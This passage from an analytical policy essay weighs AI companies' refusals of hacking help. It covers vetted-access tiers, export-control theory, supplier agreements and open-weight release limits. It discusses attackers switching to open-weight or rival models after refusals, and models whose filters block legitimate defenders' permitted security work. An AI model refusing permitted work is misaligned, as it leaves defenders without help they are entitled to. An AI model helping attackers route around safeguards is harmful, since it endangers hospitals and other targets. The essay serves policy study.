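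In October, a series of serious vulnerability disclosures became known as "Black October". In response, Lambert, an advocate of open models, reconsidered his views in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026). His best guess was that more people were working to repair the internet's software. A disclosed vulnerability is often a defender's success, so the increase in disclosures does not measure how many criminals had switched to open models.

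States have the widest range because they attack the best-defended networks, where a model that can't finish a difficult exploit is least useful, but also employ experts who can finish it themselves. They can also retrain a model for the purpose. Nearly all of them could switch to an open-weight model if they wanted to, and a refusal may take away little more than the convenience that led GTG-1002 to Claude. Running a model privately also lets an intelligence agency hide what it is trying to break into from foreign companies, which no hosted product allows.

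## Vetted access and joint limits as alternatives to one company's refusal

A company that can't tell defenders from attackers by their requests can offer vetted access, which gives restricted capabilities only to users whose identity or purpose it has checked. In the earlier formula, this reduces the share of defenders the company wrongly blocks, but attackers can still switch to an open-weight model or a less careful company. An agreement among suppliers affects the other half of the formula by removing some of those substitutes.

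### Verifying the customer instead of the country

Lin and Trachtman (2018), in *Using International Export Controls to Bolster Cyber Defenses*, proposed licensing intrusion tools according to who receives them, not where the recipient is. They thought location was a poor guide to which government can obtain software. A government can reach computers abroad through an investment or a bribed employee, and may have no control over some computers at home. Letting officials approve trustworthy recipients in advance would also make the excessive breadth of the Wassenaar definition less of a problem.

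The United States already approved some buyers of other controlled goods in India and China this way. Lin and Trachtman wanted to extend this approval to companies that develop software together and their customers, including police forces and intelligence agencies, on three conditions. First, someone would investigate each recipient's safeguards and intended use, and the recipient and its employees would sign contracts not to pass the software on. Second, the recipient would accept audits by the exporting government, or by private auditors or local officials it had approved. Third, the host government would promise to enforce the recipient's duty of secrecy and not to interfere with it.

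The host government's promise is the weak point, because the local intelligence service could order a bank to hand over an exploit generator that its security team had received. Lin and Trachtman expected governments to join because their countries would gain software and expertise, and suggested punishing both the company and the government if a tool leaked. But investigators would have to show which government had carried out an attack and which company's software it had used. A hidden mark in the code could identify the company, but a thief who knew about the mark could remove it. Lin and Trachtman conceded that such difficulties might leave the scheme with little practical effect.

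Hosted AI models avoid part of this problem because a vetted customer never receives a copy of the model. An intelligence service can seize only the model's answers, and the provider can monitor the account and close it. The intelligence service could still make the customer ask questions on its behalf.

### Project Glasswing and trusted access

When Anthropic held back Mythos Preview in April 2026, it chose the first users itself. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists 11 outside partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and mentions more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They could use the model to look for flaws and run test attacks on their systems.

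In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including operators of power, water and health services. For most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Choosing such partners protects many people for each organisation admitted. But Anthropic also expected hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers to need the most advanced tools, and 200 partners are at most one in a thousand of those.

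By October, Glasswing had helped uncover more than 100,000 vulnerabilities, according to Reuters' *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* (2026). That month Anthropic combined the project with its Cyber Verification Program, to which security professionals apply. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says its generally available models block most cyber work, so for many professionals this programme now determines whether they can use Claude for much of their job. The table summarises the terms in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*.

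| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work allowed | Incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
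| Main checks | Identity, description of the work, login security | Also background checks and evidence of skill or past work | Also authority to test such systems, reviewed with the US government |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

Every tier prohibits extortion, mass destruction of data and any request with a stated malicious purpose.

OpenAI aimed to admit more people with lighter checks. Its Trusted Access for Cyber program, launched in February 2026, verifies individuals' identities automatically. In April, OpenAI announced in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it was expanding the program to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, but it did not say how many it had already admitted. All members get existing models that refuse security work less often. Those who provide further proof that they are defenders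 can request GPT-5.4-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to refuse less and to analyse compiled programs without their source code. Members still may not steal data, create malware or test systems without permission, according to *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026).

OpenAI wrote in April that it did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", but its newest security model, GPT-6 Cyber, is harder to get. Shao (2026) reports in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* that the model went first to a small number of approved customers. According to TrustList's software directory entry *GPT-6-Cyber* (2026), a customer needs OpenAI's highest level of security access and then a separate approval for this model.

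### Getting in during an attack

Vetting takes time that an incident responder may not have. Anthropic aims to decide on applications for Defense Access, the tier that covers incident response, within two days. The attack on Hugging Face lasted about five days, so a team that applied when it noticed a similar intrusion might not get access until late in the attack or during the clean-up.

Some applicants have waited much less. Van de Meer (2026), in *Anthropic Cyber Verification Program*, says he applied after a filter interrupted his work and got access the same day. AppSec Santa (2026) describes a researcher whom Claude blocked in the morning and Anthropic approved in the afternoon. Both applied under the older, single-tier programme. People who get a quick answer may also be more likely to write about it.

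The hospital's penetration tester would have to plan further ahead. Her firm needs Red Team Access and then a separate approval to use Claude for clients, which takes about another week. Even if Anthropic met both targets, she would wait three weeks. She might still get refusals, because Anthropic warns approved users that its filters may block permitted work.

Approval doesn't solve the problem of client confidentiality either, because Anthropic normally keeps programme members' data to monitor for misuse. Some customers are exempt.

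### Defenders left out and attackers let in

Many of the first members are large organisations. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) lists 17 organisations that had signed up. Eight are banks or investment firms, and none is a hospital. OpenAI has also offered $10 million in credits to security teams, but it wants applicants with a proven record of finding and fixing flaws.

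Small testing firms without accreditation or recent public credit for finding a flaw can still apply to Anthropic for vetted access. They need a business registration at least a year old, public information about their services, two certified testers and evidence of recent work. A tester who works alone can't meet these conditions. Independent researchers can get only Defense Access, which doesn't include writing exploits. Under these rules, Grant Willcox, the British student who modified exploits to test a Microsoft tool, would have needed an organisation to apply for him.

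Anthropic offers some of these people security findings instead of access to the restricted model. In October, it announced free scans for open-source projects (Anthropic, 2026), so a volunteer who maintains a small program can have it checked for flaws. Scans are less useful in an emergency, when each thing a responder discovers raises new questions.

Foreign defenders also depend on the US government. Its directive of 12 June barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) adds that the government's letter gave no details of its security concern. *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department lifted the limits after a review. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, a set of US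 organisations then regained access to Mythos 5 with the government's approval.

In its guide *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advises AI companies and their customers to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality. A German hospital that relies on vetted access to an American model could lose that access overnight for reasons unrelated to its conduct, whereas nobody could withdraw an open-weight model already on its server.

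Vetted accounts are also more valuable to steal, because the model refuses them less. Anthropic requires members of Defense Access to replace their programs' login keys at least every seven days. If they replace them weekly, a key stolen at a random moment works for three and a half days on average. That may be long enough to develop an exploit, since GLM-5.3's fastest Firefox exploit took only 12 hours. From 15 December, Defense Access will no longer allow such keys and will require a login method that resists phishing. These measures don't stop an employee who misuses her own account, so Anthropic has to rely on monitoring and, in the higher tiers, background checks.

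In the earlier worked example, if vetting restores half of the protection that defenders lose under a refusal, it still does more harm than good when it admits more than three of the 18 blocked attackers. Defenders lose 412 units of protection, so restoring half gains 206. Each attacker who passes the checks can do 100 units of harm, compared with an average of 42 after a refusal, which adds 58 units per attacker. Three attackers add 174 units of harm, and four add 232.

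### Does one defector undo the good?

Vetting doesn't affect attackers' substitutes, so a supplier that wants to reduce displacement needs other suppliers to refuse too. Lin and Trachtman call export control of intrusion software a weakest-link game. In economics, this means that the smallest contribution determines how much everybody gets, just as the lowest section of a sea wall determines how well it protects an island. In their view, a restriction achieves its purpose only if every potential producer complies, and the more successful it is, the more a seller can gain by breaking it.

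This is right if all producers sell equally good products. Suppose instead that three suppliers offer an attacker help of quality 100, 90 and 50, and that he can switch freely to the best one that will serve him.

| Who refuses | Quality of the best help left | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Only the best supplier | 90 | 10% |
| Only the second-best | 100 | 0% |
| The two best | 50 | 50% |
| All three | None | 100% |

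The second-best supplier prevents no harm by restricting access alone, but if it joins the best supplier, the harm prevented rises from 10% to 50%. A partial restriction is therefore useful as long as the remaining suppliers are worse, and suppliers of similar quality gain the most by acting together. Lin and Trachtman concede that export controls may reduce the capabilities even of countries that develop their own intrusion software, such as China and Russia, and would work better against less capable countries.

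They also suggest that members recruit the missing suppliers by no longer selling intrusion software to states that stay out. They admit that some states might accept this punishment and keep their freedom to export. For AI, members could withhold vetted access from countries whose developers don't join. But a country with good models of its own would lose little, and much of the damage would fall on its hospitals and other defenders.

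### What AI companies could agree on

The leading hosted models resemble the two best suppliers in the table, and open-weight models resemble the third. In the earlier example, if one company refuses alone and 95% of its refused attackers move to an equally good hosted rival, the result is a net loss of 204. If all the hosted companies refuse, the best substitute is an open-weight model that is 60% as good, and only 70% of refused attackers move to it. The result is then a net gain of 632, without any agreement from the open-weight developers.

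Defenders lose more under the agreement, 412 units instead of 294, because it takes away their alternatives too. If all the companies use similar checks, a small testing firm that fails one company's check may fail the others as well.

AI companies already cooperate to some extent. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) describes working with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-backed non-profit, to build a shared understanding of threats and best practices. This cooperation doesn't commit any of them to refusing the same requests.

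Some safety policies allow a company to refuse less if a rival refuses less. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, lets the company lower its required safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without them. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

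A clause like this makes sense for one company that considers only the difference its own actions make. If every company has one, a single defector can cause all the others to lower their safeguards. That would end a partial restriction that had been useful and make Lin and Trachtman's description accurate. But the clause may also discourage defection, because a company that expects its rivals to follow can expect to gain fewer customers. Anthropic's rule for Fable 5 allows the model to find flaws that other widely available models can find. This rule is safer because a rival's release affects only the tasks that the rival's model can do.

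A promise to pause development is harder for one company to keep than a policy of refusing hacking requests, because refusing loses it some customers, while pausing may end its position as a leading developer. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reports that the organisers of a November statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" cited this decision. Yet four months after dropping the commitments, the company gave Fable 5's filters their largest safety margin so far.

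On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The suggested measure is perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game.

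Perplexity would be a particularly poor measure for a limit on hacking. Engineers can check it, as they can the computing speeds on the Wassenaar list, but it doesn't show whether a model can write a browser exploit. OpenAI produced GPT-5.4-Cyber by training an existing model further and making it refuse less, which might hardly have changed its perplexity on general text. Companies that wanted to limit hacking ability would do better to use hacking tests, such as AISI's simulated networks.

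Any such agreement could also lead to a lawsuit. Lin and Trachtman warned in 2018 that a contract among suppliers might raise competition-law issues in some countries. In September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI over their leaders' public support for slowing AI development, which the subscribers call an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the experts who answered opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

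An agreement to refuse requests for ransomware is probably easier to defend in court than a general slowdown, because it withholds only help with crimes. An agreement to sell help with penetration testing only to vetted customers is riskier, since it denies a lawful service to others willing to pay for it. Companies would not need to agree among themselves if a government imposed the same limit on all of them. Lin and Trachtman see solving such cooperation problems as a main role of government.

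The June directive restricted only one company, so attackers could still use other hosted models. Anthropic objected to the directive but thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law.

### Restricting open-weight releases

An agreement among companies that host their models loses value as open-weight models catch up. Suppose the open model in the example becomes 90% as good and 90% of refused attackers switch to it, while the share of blocked defenders who switch stays at half. The net benefit falls from 632 to about 19. With open models only four to seven months behind, the companies would have to keep shifting their limits to newer abilities. In June, Anthropic expected many other developers to have models like Mythos Preview within six to 12 months, and warned that those developers could release them without safeguards.

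Governments could restrict open-weight releases directly, for example by requiring a licence before a developer publishes a model that is good at hacking. The main argument for this is that a release is permanent, and companies that offer only hosted models can't make up for it by being more careful with their own.

Most of the leading open-weight developers are Chinese, so an American licensing rule would mainly restrict their American competitors and leave attackers' best substitutes available. Opponents would also object that publishing a model is protected speech. Courts accepted this argument for encryption source code, but they might decide differently about a model's parameters, which people don't read the way they read a program.

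If the United States instead banned the use of Chinese models at home, criminals would ignore the ban and law-abiding defenders would lose a tool. Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, points out that such a ban would have kept Hugging Face from using GLM-5.2 after the hosted models had failed to help. He accepts that Chinese models could contain back doors, but wants officials to weigh risks and benefits in each context rather than judge a model by its country of origin. This is a good argument against a general ban, but not for making every new open-weight model available to everybody on the day its developer finishes it.

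Delaying the release of open models would be less drastic. Z.AI gave GLM-5.3 to vetted security partners before it published the weights, and other developers could agree to do the same for a fixed period. In the earlier example of the hospital's quarterly updates, an open model that appeared after seven months instead of four came too late for attackers to use the flaw. An agreed delay of three months could have the same effect, and defenders would still get the open model eventually.

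Chinese developers would have to join, and they would give up some of their commercial advantage by waiting. Their government has a reason to encourage them, because Chinese hospitals have unpatched software too. But every developer with a model of similar quality would have to keep to the agreement. Lin and Trachtman's fear is justified here, because one early release would end the delay for everyone.
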